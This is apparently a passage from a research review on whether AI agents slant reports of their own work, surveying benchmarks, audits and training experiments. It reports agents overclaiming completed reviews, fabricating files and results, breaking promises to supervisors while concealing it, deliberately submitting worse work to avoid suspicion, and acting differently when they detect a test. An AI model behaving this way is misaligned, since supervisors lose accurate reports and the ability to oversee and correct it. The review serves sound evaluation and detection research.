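The credibility ratings and the factual questions concerned different texts, so these results don't show that people trust the same texts that misinform them. Readers of the retold library article did rate it as less informative. A supervisor might notice that a report has lost detail, but it is harder to notice that it has lost its hedges, because the remaining sentences still read well.

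### Earlier models

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, using six models and three instructions. When the models were told to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, the mix of positive and negative texts stayed much the same. When they were told to continue the text or take inspiration from it, the texts tended to become more positive. Writing a status report is closer to rephrasing, though summarizing allows more freedom. Perez and colleagues also cite earlier chain experiments by Acerbi and Stubbersfield in which a model, like people, favored negative information.

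The 2025 measurements by Alessa and colleagues covered four models that were already old, each summarizing 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. A classifier labeled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the changes in each direction gives the following shares of all summaries:

| | Reviews: more positive | Reviews: more negative | Interviews: more positive | Interviews: more negative |
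|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

With 1,000 texts per test, a difference of less than about three points could be chance. The direction of the shift varied most clearly in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. It made reviews more negative on balance, mostly by turning positive reviews into neutral summaries, but made interviews more positive. Positive to neutral was the most common change in all four models' review summaries, but in the other three models, changes in the opposite direction roughly canceled it out. A baseline gap measured on Phi-3 Mini's reviews would have had the wrong sign for its interviews.

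### Causes that need no motive

A tendency toward moderate tone could produce both of Phi-3 Mini's results. If most reviews are favorable and most emotional interviews are about something bad, a model that pulls everything toward neutral will make the reviews sound less positive and the interviews less negative. This explanation also fits the browser study, where 78 percent of the most engaging articles received less engaging summaries and 40 percent of the dullest received more engaging ones. The same tendency appears when models rewrite without summarizing. When Llama 3.1 improved people's written arguments in *CLEAR* (2025), 335 texts became noticeably less positive and 211 noticeably more positive, with an overall shift toward a neutral tone.

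The source of the preference is less clear. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. In a 2024 comparison of two models before and after the second stage, Perez and colleagues found no large shift in positivity, which suggests that the preference was already in the original text. Later models may differ. If raters did reward a pleasant tone, the resulting slant would meet the definition of motivated distortion, even in a summary of a stranger's life. An ordinary model's baseline gap may therefore include some slant that training rewarded, and subtracting it isolates only what the stake in this particular report adds.

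Salience can also affect which information survives. Ghafouri and Ferrara classed the arguments in their two debates as strong or weak by how readily people think of them and find them persuasive. When all four arguments in a debate shared a text, 25 percent of the key ideas in the strong arguments survived, compared with 14 percent in the weak ones. Sharing a text lowered survival by 15 percentage points for the weak arguments and 3 for the strong ones, although with only eight arguments this difference could be chance. In an agent's log, a dramatic failure might displace a gradual problem that matters more, and an impressive success might displace both.

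Some information is lost before the model reads anything. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes how the software around an agent shortens tool output to fit a fixed size limit, and notes that what is lost depends on how the cutting rule interacts with the data's structure. If the software keeps only the top of a log that lists exceptions last, the model never sees the bad news and can't report it, whatever its incentives.

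Handing work from one agent to another can weaken a warning without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies safety blockers, findings that should stop the next step until someone resolves them. In its example, the next agent's record still mentions that a message lacks approval but no longer requires that approval before the message is sent.

Garbling alone can turn bad news into good. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate documents out of English and back, up to 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a passing car. After 10 rounds through Thai, a bus had received the fine. After 50, the bus was receiving compensation, and after 100, a small car was. Mohamed and colleagues measured how many facts survived, not whether the errors favored good news, and such errors could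 just as well turn a payment into a fine.

### What the instruction changes

In the retelling experiments, changing the instruction once raised the ratings of anxious and angry posts more than the previous 100 calls had. The prompt for those calls was to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent, and the final prompt was to share the text with a human reader. After this last step, the share of anxious posts that still read as anxious fell from 96 percent to 27 percent, and 55 percent read as hopeful. The average rating of the anxious posts rose from 2.6 to 5.1, which is on the positive side of the scale. Angry posts rose from 2.2 to 3.7, while joyful ones stayed at 6.8.

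Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that mentioning a human reader brings out the model's training to be helpful, which leads it to write more positively. That is plausible, and worrying for anyone who reads the last report in a chain. But the final prompt also stopped asking for the important parts, and the length of the text could change, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the audience. The final step hardly changed the number of facts in the library article, which went from 8.7 to 8.8 out of 26.

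Naming a different audience doesn't always have a large effect. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), three models summarized clinical trials for patients and two other audiences, and no audience systematically received more faithful summaries than another. Unsupported claims were the main fault throughout and were slightly worse for patients. One person scored the 51 outputs behind this comparison, and the scores did not distinguish good news from bad.

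The amount of guidance matters too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five models. When a one-sentence request replaced the models' detailed instructions, the human summaries' win rate on faithfulness rose from 68 to 74 percent, so the models did somewhat worse with less guidance. Mohamed and colleagues found that tighter prompts reduced drift in their translation chains, and Perez and colleagues found that looser instructions pulled texts more strongly toward the tone a model tends to produce. An open-ended request such as "tell me how it went" probably leaves the most room for any slant a model has.

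To measure the effect of a prompt's wording alone, an experimenter has to keep the summary length fixed. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) compared a prompt that capped summaries at 100 words with an uncapped prompt that asked for the information most useful to a service agent, and it acknowledges that this comparison can't separate the effects of length and wording. In the cleaner design of *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), every summary is three sentences long, and the prompt asks the model to emphasize either positive outcomes or negative consequences. This tests how well a model follows an explicit request for a slant, but an operator also needs to know whether a neutral-sounding instruction has a similar effect.

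The same design can answer that question with a reworded prompt. The logistics agent's model could summarize the same logs twice in four sentences, once "for another agent" and once "for your supervisor", with the rest of the prompt unchanged. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) contains a prompt of this type, which asks a model to rewrite a summary for a new audience from the same source at roughly the same length. If the experimenter also reverses the outcome of randomly chosen findings, any difference between the two sets of reports in their fidelity gap must come from the named reader or from chance.

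An operator can't take the baseline gap from a study of news, life stories or product reviews, because the gap can favor good or bad news and changes with the model, the material and the instruction. Even a baseline from the same model and logs can mislead if its prompt addresses another agent and the reporting prompt addresses a human, because the operator could mistake the effect of that difference in wording for a motive.

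## Do AI agents slant reports of their own work?

An agent reporting on its own work may have a stake in what the report says, unlike a model summarizing a news article. Users and graders often see only the report, so training can reward work that merely looks finished. Studies from late 2025 and 2026 that compared agents' reports with their logs found many false claims of success. These claims alone don't show that the reports are slanted, because an honest agent can wrongly believe it has finished, and some of the studies count only overstatements.

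### Claiming to have read the files

In OverclaimBench, the file-review benchmark that Smyth and colleagues released in September 2026, the agent writes a one-page brief on each set of files. The five tasks are a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether a software release can go ahead, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Every tool works, and the agent's instructions include saying how it scoped its review. Each task's files fit in the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model tested.

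Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues checked the tool calls to see whether text from every file had reached the agent or one of its subagents. A single line that occurred in no other file was enough to count. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. A language model then sorted the reports on those runs:

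| What the report said about the gap | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Admission: it disclosed that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| Omission: it neither disclosed the gap nor claimed a full review | 213 | 27.5% |
| Overclaim: it claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report "misleading" if it fails to mention that a review was incomplete or claims that it was complete. Reports were misleading in 80.4 percent of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed a full review, whereas Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 10 percent of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 66 percent. Counting only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the twelve models by a wide margin, but it falls near the middle when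 omissions are also counted.

The one-page limit can't explain the overclaims, since "I read all 100 files" is about as long as "I read 60 of the 100 files". The limit could explain some omissions, but the agents had been asked about scope and could have answered in a short sentence.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read almost all of it. If the main cause were losing track of a few files in a long session, overclaims should have clustered among nearly complete reviews. A person who had read only a tenth of a pile of papers would know it, but a language model doesn't necessarily keep track of how much it has read. It may write that it reviewed everything because reviews usually contain a sentence like that. Smyth and colleagues deliberately use a definition that requires no judgment about intent.

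The 67.9 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### What the unread files contained

Each task contained one to four planted defects, such as a backup job that reports success when it fails or a billing service that stores and returns full card numbers. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 2 percent of the time when they had not. Agents that claimed a full review without having done one missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that had touched every file missed 32 percent.

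Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77 percent, but they warned their readers. These figures pool tasks of different difficulty, and admissions were especially common in the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. The 77 percent therefore doesn't mean that candid agents are worse reviewers.

Some agents missed a defect in the material they reviewed. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to approve or reject a faulty proof in a single file. When the model approved the proof, its report restated the faulty step in its correct form, as if the file had contained the standard argument. The reports also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognized a familiar proof and did not check the one it was given. If so, this would be error rather than bias in the terms used for project managers, but the agent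 still gave a false assurance about its own work.

### When subagents do the reading

In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Six models (three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI) did the same five tasks 20 times under each rule, for a total of 1,200 runs. The percentages they published correspond to these counts:

| | Subagents prohibited (600 runs) | Subagents required (600 runs) |
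|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Overclaims | 207 | 98 |
| Omissions | 69 | 85 |
| Admissions | 66 | 12 |

Delegation reduced the number of misleading reports by a third, from 276 to 183, because agents completed more reviews. But among the reviews that remained incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81 to 94 percent. These figures favor delegation for an operator who wants fewer false assurances overall, although when a review is incomplete, the operator is less likely to learn that from the report.

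The higher share does not show that delegation makes agents less honest, because the lead agent may have had no information about the gaps in coverage. The average run touched 97 percent of the files with subagents and 87 percent without them, so many of the remaining gaps were probably small and easy to overlook. Smyth and colleagues counted what the subagents read as part of the lead agent's coverage, but the lead agent may have seen only the subagents' reports. If a subagent wrote that it had finished its part, the lead agent could repeat that claim in good faith. This explanation would fit both the drop in overclaims and the rise in omissions. Testing it would require comparing what each subagent read with what it told the lead agent.

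According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A supervisor who traced a subagent's false claim only as far as the lead agent would blame the wrong agent.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

The agents in OverclaimBench could have done all the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents 200 tasks that they could not complete as requested, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or irrelevant. Their term for what followed, "agentic upward deception", comes from research on employees who mislead their superiors. To define it, they use a function Φ that equals 1 if a task appears successful and 0 if it appears to have failed. It can judge the task either from the agent's final report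 R or from the full log τ, given the user's goal g. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Since Φ is either 0 or 1, a report counts as "deceptive" only when it indicates success and the log indicates failure. Reporting failure after finishing a task would not count, and it could not happen here because no task could succeed as requested. An agent that ignored its log and chose what to report by flipping a coin would therefore be "deceptive" half the time.

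The averages for the eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, were higher than that:

| Obstacle | Agent did not disclose it | Agent fabricated the file |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was disabled | 62.5% | |
| The file lacked the necessary information | 76.4% | |
| The agent could open only a similarly named decoy | 53.6% | |
| There was no download tool | 72.0% | 22.3% |
| The requested file did not exist online | 60.7% | 45.0% |

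For the decoy, the figure counts agents that also answered from its contents. In some logs the agent's own code printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave the user a specific dose. Neither ignorance nor shortening can explain that, since shortening a report doesn't fill in a missing medical record. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if either its report or the invented file contained any hint that the contents were synthetic. GPT-5 scored zero when the file did not exist, because it labeled its made-up files, but it didn't report the failure in 72.5 percent of the tasks without a download tool.

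Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models, and the results separate omission from fabrication fairly well. Many prompts had required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no place to write "I could not open the file". When the researchers removed that requirement, the average share of undisclosed failures fell from 90 to 57.5 percent, so part of the concealment came from the format.

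In other tasks, the agent had to download a file and then use it in a second step. When Guo and colleagues removed the second step, undisclosed download failures fell by 20 points for one model, 14 for another and 2.5 for the third, but the agents fabricated files at least as often as before. The agents may have omitted some failures from their reports on the two-step tasks because they had more to cover, but that can't explain the fabricated files.

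Telling the agents not to guess and to report any anomaly cut the average rate from about 75 to 35 percent. So in many cases the agents could have reported the failure but left it out. The drop doesn't show why they left it out, because an instruction can correct a habit as well as override an interest.

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which requires an intent to deceive. One is that developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and a model may keep producing them when it has nothing to base them on. The other is that tool failures appear only as short text messages, which a model may treat as minor glitches. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show whether the reports are motivated distortion, because training rewarded the misstatement, or errors, because the agent misjudged what had happened.

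### Reports from real work

Yang and colleagues studied reports that coding agents had written for real developers. They randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and checked one report per session against the records. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. Reports could enter the sample whether or not anyone had complained about them, so this is the best available estimate of how often such reports contain a false or unsupported claim. The sample covers only developers who chose to make their logs public, and Yang and colleagues do not present the result as a rate for all coding agents.

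Of the 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, 69.3 percent overstated success. The rest misreported an observation, credited evidence to the wrong thing or gave a faulty technical explanation. These errors don't consistently make the work look better or worse, so the remaining claims should not be read as understatements.

Most of this pattern could arise just because users challenge false reports of success more often than false reports of failure. Suppose agents make each error 100 times, and users challenge 30 of the false successes, because something breaks, but only 5 of the false failures. Then 30 of the 35 challenged claims (86 percent) overstate success, even though the agents made both errors equally often.

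The individual cases look more like poor checking than concealment. One agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another ran a code-checking tool but filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". The agent saw "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The agent had cut the output before reading it, then claimed more than the remaining line could support. A supervisor who saw only "All clean" might well suspect the agent of slanting its report.

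### Honest agents that stop too early

An agent's honest mistakes about its own work are mostly false claims of success, because it stops when it believes a task is done and keeps working when it believes the task has failed. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, each attempt works 70 percent of the time, and the agent's own check gives the wrong verdict one time in ten, in either direction. After the first attempt, it believes that 3 of its 30 failures work and that 7 of its 70 successes are broken. It reports the 3 as done, but it goes back to the 7 and sooner or later finds that they work.

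If the agent continues until every task passes its check, and later attempts also work 70 percent of the time, it ends up with about four false reports of success and none of failure, even though its checks are equally likely to pass bad work and to fail good work, and it always reports what it believes.

A fair baseline for a coding agent therefore already favors success. To show a slant, a study would have to find more false successes than the agent's faulty checks would produce, so it would have to know what the agent believed when it wrote the report. The argument is weaker for OverclaimBench because an agent's own log records whether it opened a file, while deciding whether a fix works takes judgment.

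### Is misreporting becoming more common?

Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from the annotations in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), so the two studies do not confirm each other independently. Tang and colleagues analyzed 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and a second public source. They had a language model find each episode in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass discarded episodes that the conversation did not support. Of the remaining 16,118 episodes, 22.58 percent involved an agent misreporting its own work.

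Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of such episodes fell relative to the number of user messages, while the share that involved misreporting rose. That share can rise even if misreporting becomes rarer. For example, if the total number of episodes fell from 100 to 60 and the number involving misreporting fell from 20 to 15, the share would rise from 20 to 25 percent.

Sessions in which developers ran the agent from a command line also became more common late in the period. Misreporting made up 27 percent of episodes in those sessions, compared with 20 percent in sessions inside a code editor. The share still rose within each kind of session, but not by a statistically significant amount. The trend is therefore weak evidence that agents have become more inclined to overstate their work.

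Two other results are consistent with agents misjudging their own code. Faulty code and misreporting occurred in the same session 1.2 times as often as expected by chance. For about half of the misreporting, the annotating model could not determine a cause from the conversation. Tang and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that training may reward correct code and finished-looking answers more than honest reporting, but they did not test this.

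### Finding false claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses the model GPT-6 Astra to split a report into checkable claims and compare each with the log. It checks for the kinds of error found in the challenged claims and is not given what the user said afterwards. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and logs and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

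They tested both on 2,356 claims that people had already labeled. The published rates imply that 484 of these were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught 421 of them and raised 42 false alarms, while the simple question caught 289 and raised 78. Yang and colleagues summarize this as a macro-F1 score of 93.06 percent against 80.42. (F1 combines the share of true cases caught with the share of alarms that are right, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims.)

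Some of the false alarms are debatable. In one, FaithDetector flagged as unsupported an agent's claim that an installation had created a certain file. The installation normally creates that file, but the agent had not checked that it was there. The scores also depend on human labels that may share some of the detector's mistakes. A tool like this could screen reports before anyone relies on them, but it can't determine why a claim is false, and Yang and colleagues did not score the flagged claims by whether they made the agent look good.

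### Traders who seldom lied

One experiment counted misstatements in both directions and found very few. *Language–Action Decoupling* (Zhang, Febbo and Saini, 2026) simulated a trading firm in which two traders reported their positions to a manager who could not see the real ones. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, played every role. The simulator tracked each trader's true position, so any report above or below it counted as a misreport.

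Under one set of rules, a formula adjusted the traders' budgets based on what they had actually done, and a false report gained them nothing. Under the other, the manager divided the capital based on their reports. If the traders had slanted their reports to win capital, they should have misreported more often under the second set. They misreported less often, in 4 of 1,200 decisions compared with 23 of 1,200 under the first.

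The difference doesn't establish that an incentive makes agents more honest. Eleven of the 23 misreports came from one of the five levels of pressure that the simulated founder put on the firm, and decisions within a run influence one another, so the difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues consider misreports too rare to explain. They also point out that the second set of rules made it possible for a lie to be profitable but didn't establish that it would be. Three of the four misreports came before a division of capital, and those traders lost a little on average.

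The traders were more willing to leave things out. In 63 decisions under the first set of rules and 47 under the second, they withheld market information that would have helped the firm. But they withheld it from each other, as rivals for rank and budget, so this is weak evidence about how agents report to a supervisor.

The task may explain much of the contrast with the other studies. A trader had just chosen its position, so it could report it correctly without further work. It had no unfinished work to cover up, and a position is neither good nor bad news. In OverclaimBench, an agent must read 240 proofs to truthfully claim it has read them, so a false claim saves it that work. Misreporting may depend more on how much work a false report saves than on what the reader does with it. An experimenter could test this by making the same file review longer or shorter.

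### What developers say about their own models

Developers' own figures suggest some progress. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations and had its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the last reply. Sol misrepresented what work it had done about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same kind of replay. OpenAI used a loose threshold for statistical significance and did not correct for testing many behaviors at once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The company still lists overclaimed success among the typical low-severity problems in coding work.

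In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol. Given the classification above, most overclaims would not be in that count, so the result does not show whether they became more or less common. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, in that it more often obeys instructions to assert things it knows to be false. But an agent could obey such instructions from an operator and still report its own work accurately.

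According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its 2025 model o3's false claims about its own actions to training in which graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. If so, the claims were motivated distortion. OpenAI then trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, which may be why GPT-5 did so well when a file did not exist. Yet the GPT-5.6 models, which came after this training, misled the reader in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Those reviews were incomplete because the agents had not read everything, not because anything was broken.

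OpenAI's monitors can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which gives some evidence of what the model knew. In one case, according to the monitor's summary, Sol decided to write in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew this was untrue. If the summary is right, the false claim was deliberate rather than an error or a lost detail.

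Other cases are harder to classify. In tests with unreliable tools, GPT-5.5 often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as if its changes had gone through. Sol more often noted that the tools were unavailable and treated the failure as temporary, or even planned to disclose it, but then sometimes presented unverified work as complete. Both models could falsely tell the user that the work was done, but GPT-5.5 had written down its decision to do so, whereas Sol's plan to disclose the problem never reached the report.

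## Which tests can show that a slant is motivated?

A fidelity gap shows the direction of a slant but not its cause. Even a gap far above the baseline gap can have several causes, because an agent reporting on its own work differs from a disinterested reporter in more than its stake. It has just gone through hundreds of its own commands and half-working fixes, so a remaining failure may look minor. It may also be careless with the truth in general, in which case it would write false reports even with nothing to gain from them. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, connects the gaming of coding tasks (passing a check without doing the intended work) with overconfident answers to single questions, such as one about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. Both may come from general carelessness, or from something like the developer's priorities.

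An operator can narrow down the cause of a slant by keeping the log the same and changing one other condition at a time. But which result would show a motive depends on what "motive" means for a trained model, and researchers disagree about that.

### What counts as a motive

One view is that a motive requires intent. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a standard definition of lying, which is making a statement one believes to be false with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. The main argument for requiring intent is that it helps predict what an agent will do next. Suppose the operator adds a rule that every report must mention equipment failures. An agent that intends to keep the supervisor ignorant of the broken crane will look for a way around the rule, perhaps by calling the crane "temporarily idle", while an agent with a bad habit will follow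 it. But intent is very hard to observe. Ren and colleagues treat it as built into their scenarios, in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, and don't test for it separately.

Other tests check whether a slant changes with the incentives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking by how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 similarly defines motivated reasoning as reaching conclusions that are convenient for the task at hand and that shift when the task changes. An experiment can establish this kind of dependence, and the operator can use the result to judge whether changing the incentive would help.

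A good reporter who learns that the supervisor cares about fuel will write more about fuel, so responsiveness alone doesn't show that a slant is motivated. The response has to follow the reporter's reward where that reward conflicts with what the reader needs.

Evaluators can also drop the word "motivated" and score only behavior. In Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1, other models probed it in about 4,100 investigations, with separate scores for important omissions, failure to disclose its own bad or lazy behavior, and false claims of completion. Scoring these behaviors doesn't require a view about their causes, and a base without vaccine is equally badly off whatever the reason. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Behavior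 scores can't predict which model will go wrong when the grader is mistaken or absent.

The most useful meaning of "motivated" for choosing a repair seems to be that the slant responds to incentives, because an operator can change an agent's incentives but not its intentions. Intent becomes important when the agent can work around the repair.

### How approval can train a slant without a plan

Training can make a model leave out bad news even if the model never considers how anyone will react. Suppose a model mentions a broken crane in 90 percent of its reports. Graders approve 40 percent of the reports that mention it and 70 percent of those that don't, perhaps only because a report with an open problem looks unfinished. The developer then trains the model to imitate the approved reports.

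Each round multiplies the odds that a report mentions the crane by 4/7, so the share of reports that mention it falls from 90 percent to 84 percent after one round and to 35 percent after five. This procedure doesn't require the model to represent the graders or want anything from them. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model can consistently earn high reward without a concept of reward, and they would not call this one a reward-seeker. The omission is still motivated distortion as defined here, because training rewarded it.

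This case also shows how a test can miss a slant that came from an incentive. If the operator tells the finished model that nobody will grade its report, it will still mention the crane 35 percent of the time, because it learned a habit rather than how to predict grades. The developer could find the cause only by changing the reward in training. If graders reversed their preferences, five more rounds of training would bring the mentions back to 90 percent.

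### Changing the stake but not the content

The easiest test is to state the stake in the prompt and see whether the fidelity gap changes. The length limit, the order of the log and general carelessness all stay the same, so they could not explain a change. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed by training them further on invented memos, news articles and papers, about 4,600 for each belief. These documents described what various parties preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no example to copy. The researchers kept the grader's preferences out of the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve them, or recognize a test and do what it thinks the evaluators want.

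Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader gave ambiguous results. In early trials, models that learned one party's preference inferred that other parties shared it, so a model that seemed to please the grader might have been trying to please the user. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each model that two parties wanted different things. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. A model that follows the leadership will be more honest in the first case than in the second, and one that follows the grader will do the opposite.

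The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then complete its coding task only by using that tool.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
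|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The difference in the rate of broken promises grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late version. Believing that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late version wrote in its reasoning, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and then used the tool without telling the supervisor.

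In a second test, which was closer to status reporting, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. The beliefs again made a small difference to the early version and a large one to the late version.

The late version might just have become better at absorbing documents or more deferential to everyone. To check, Højmark and colleagues taught the models about preferences for harmless coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, and attributed them to the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 tests, the models increasingly favoured the grader over each of the other parties as training went on, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The method also mostly identified the right party for three models that the researchers had deliberately trained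 to please a known one. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests.

These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can make honesty depend on what the model thinks its grader wants. They don't show how often this happens in released models, which also get safety training. The experiments also didn't measure which findings the models left out of a summary. An operator who can train the logistics agent's model could test for such omissions by teaching two copies opposite beliefs about whether graders like reports with open problems, then comparing the copies' fidelity gaps on the same logs.

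A motivated slant can make results look worse as well as better. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude model obtained the correct answers without authorization, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A stake test that looked only for missing bad news would have missed this case.

A test that finds no effect is harder to interpret than one that finds an effect. A game can offer a reason to lie that the players hardly use, as in the trading-firm experiment. The agent may also recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues set up a conflict between grader and user, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted code in the style that users preferred. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43 percent of audit transcripts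 for Claude Mythos 5.2, readouts of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the behavior better or worse.

### The same work under another author

If an agent wants its own work to look good, we would expect it to report its own failures less fully than another agent's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this prediction with ratings instead of reports. Ten models judged code and computer-use actions in two formats. In the neutral format, the action appeared in the user's message. In the other, it appeared in the model's own message, and the model rated it in that same message or in answer to a follow-up question.

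In the neutral format, the model rated a working code patch higher than a failing one about 99 percent of the time. This fell to 89 percent when the model rated a patch in the same message in which it wrote it, and to 92 percent when it rated the patch in the next message, mostly because failing patches got higher ratings. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral format, but 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

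So the models judged their own failures more leniently, but it doesn't look as if they were protecting their reputation. Telling a model outright that it had written the code had little effect on its rating. The bias was strongest when the model really had produced the action and weaker, or absent, when the researchers inserted someone else's work into its earlier message. Khullar and colleagues think it unlikely that the bias has the same roots as collusion between scheming models. A simpler explanation is that whatever led the model to write a bad patch also leads it to think the patch is good. (One comparison used Claude Sonnet 4 as the outside judge of GPT-5's code, so it changed the judge as well as the author.)

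An agent with this bias can mislead a supervisor while reporting exactly what it believes. An author test on reports should therefore measure the agent's judgment separately. When the logistics agent finishes, it could write its report in the same session, while a fresh copy writes one from the same log with a note that another agent did the work. Before writing, both rate how serious each failure is. If the original agent rates the failures as less serious than the copy does, it has misjudged them. If the ratings agree but the original agent still leaves out more failures, misjudgment can't be the reason. Changing only the name on the log isn't enough, since the models hardly reacted to stated authorship.

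### A different reader, a longer report

One test is to change the reader while keeping the log and the length limit the same, so that neither can explain a change in the fidelity gap. Suppose the logistics agent's gap is 20 points when it writes to a supervisor who grades it and 8 points when it writes to a repair crew that doesn't. The 12-point difference may reflect self-protection. It may also arise because a repair crew has more use for bad news, or because even a model with no stake writes more cheerfully for some readers, as the retelling experiments suggested.

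The remedy is to give the same two prompts to a copy of the model that has no stake. If the copy's gaps are 14 and 6 points, 8 of the 12 points come from the readers and only 4 depend on the stake. Detecting a 4-point difference between differences requires many findings.

The choice of readers also matters. In the o3 experiments, sensitivity grew mainly in conflicts that involved the grader. A test that compared reports to a user with reports to a company executive, neither of whom scored the agent, could miss a slant aimed at the grader. A difference between reports to a reader who has the log and reports to one who doesn't may not show motive. An agent with something to hide should be more careful with a reader who can check, but an honest agent might also leave more out for a reader who can look things up.

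Removing the length limit tests whether compression caused the omissions. If the missing findings come back, the limit probably contributed to their absence, though it may also have been an excuse. Guo and colleagues' experiment with required answer formats showed that a tight format can account for a good part of undisclosed failures. If the findings are still missing when the report has no length limit, lack of space can't be the reason, but habit, misjudgment and motive all remain possible.

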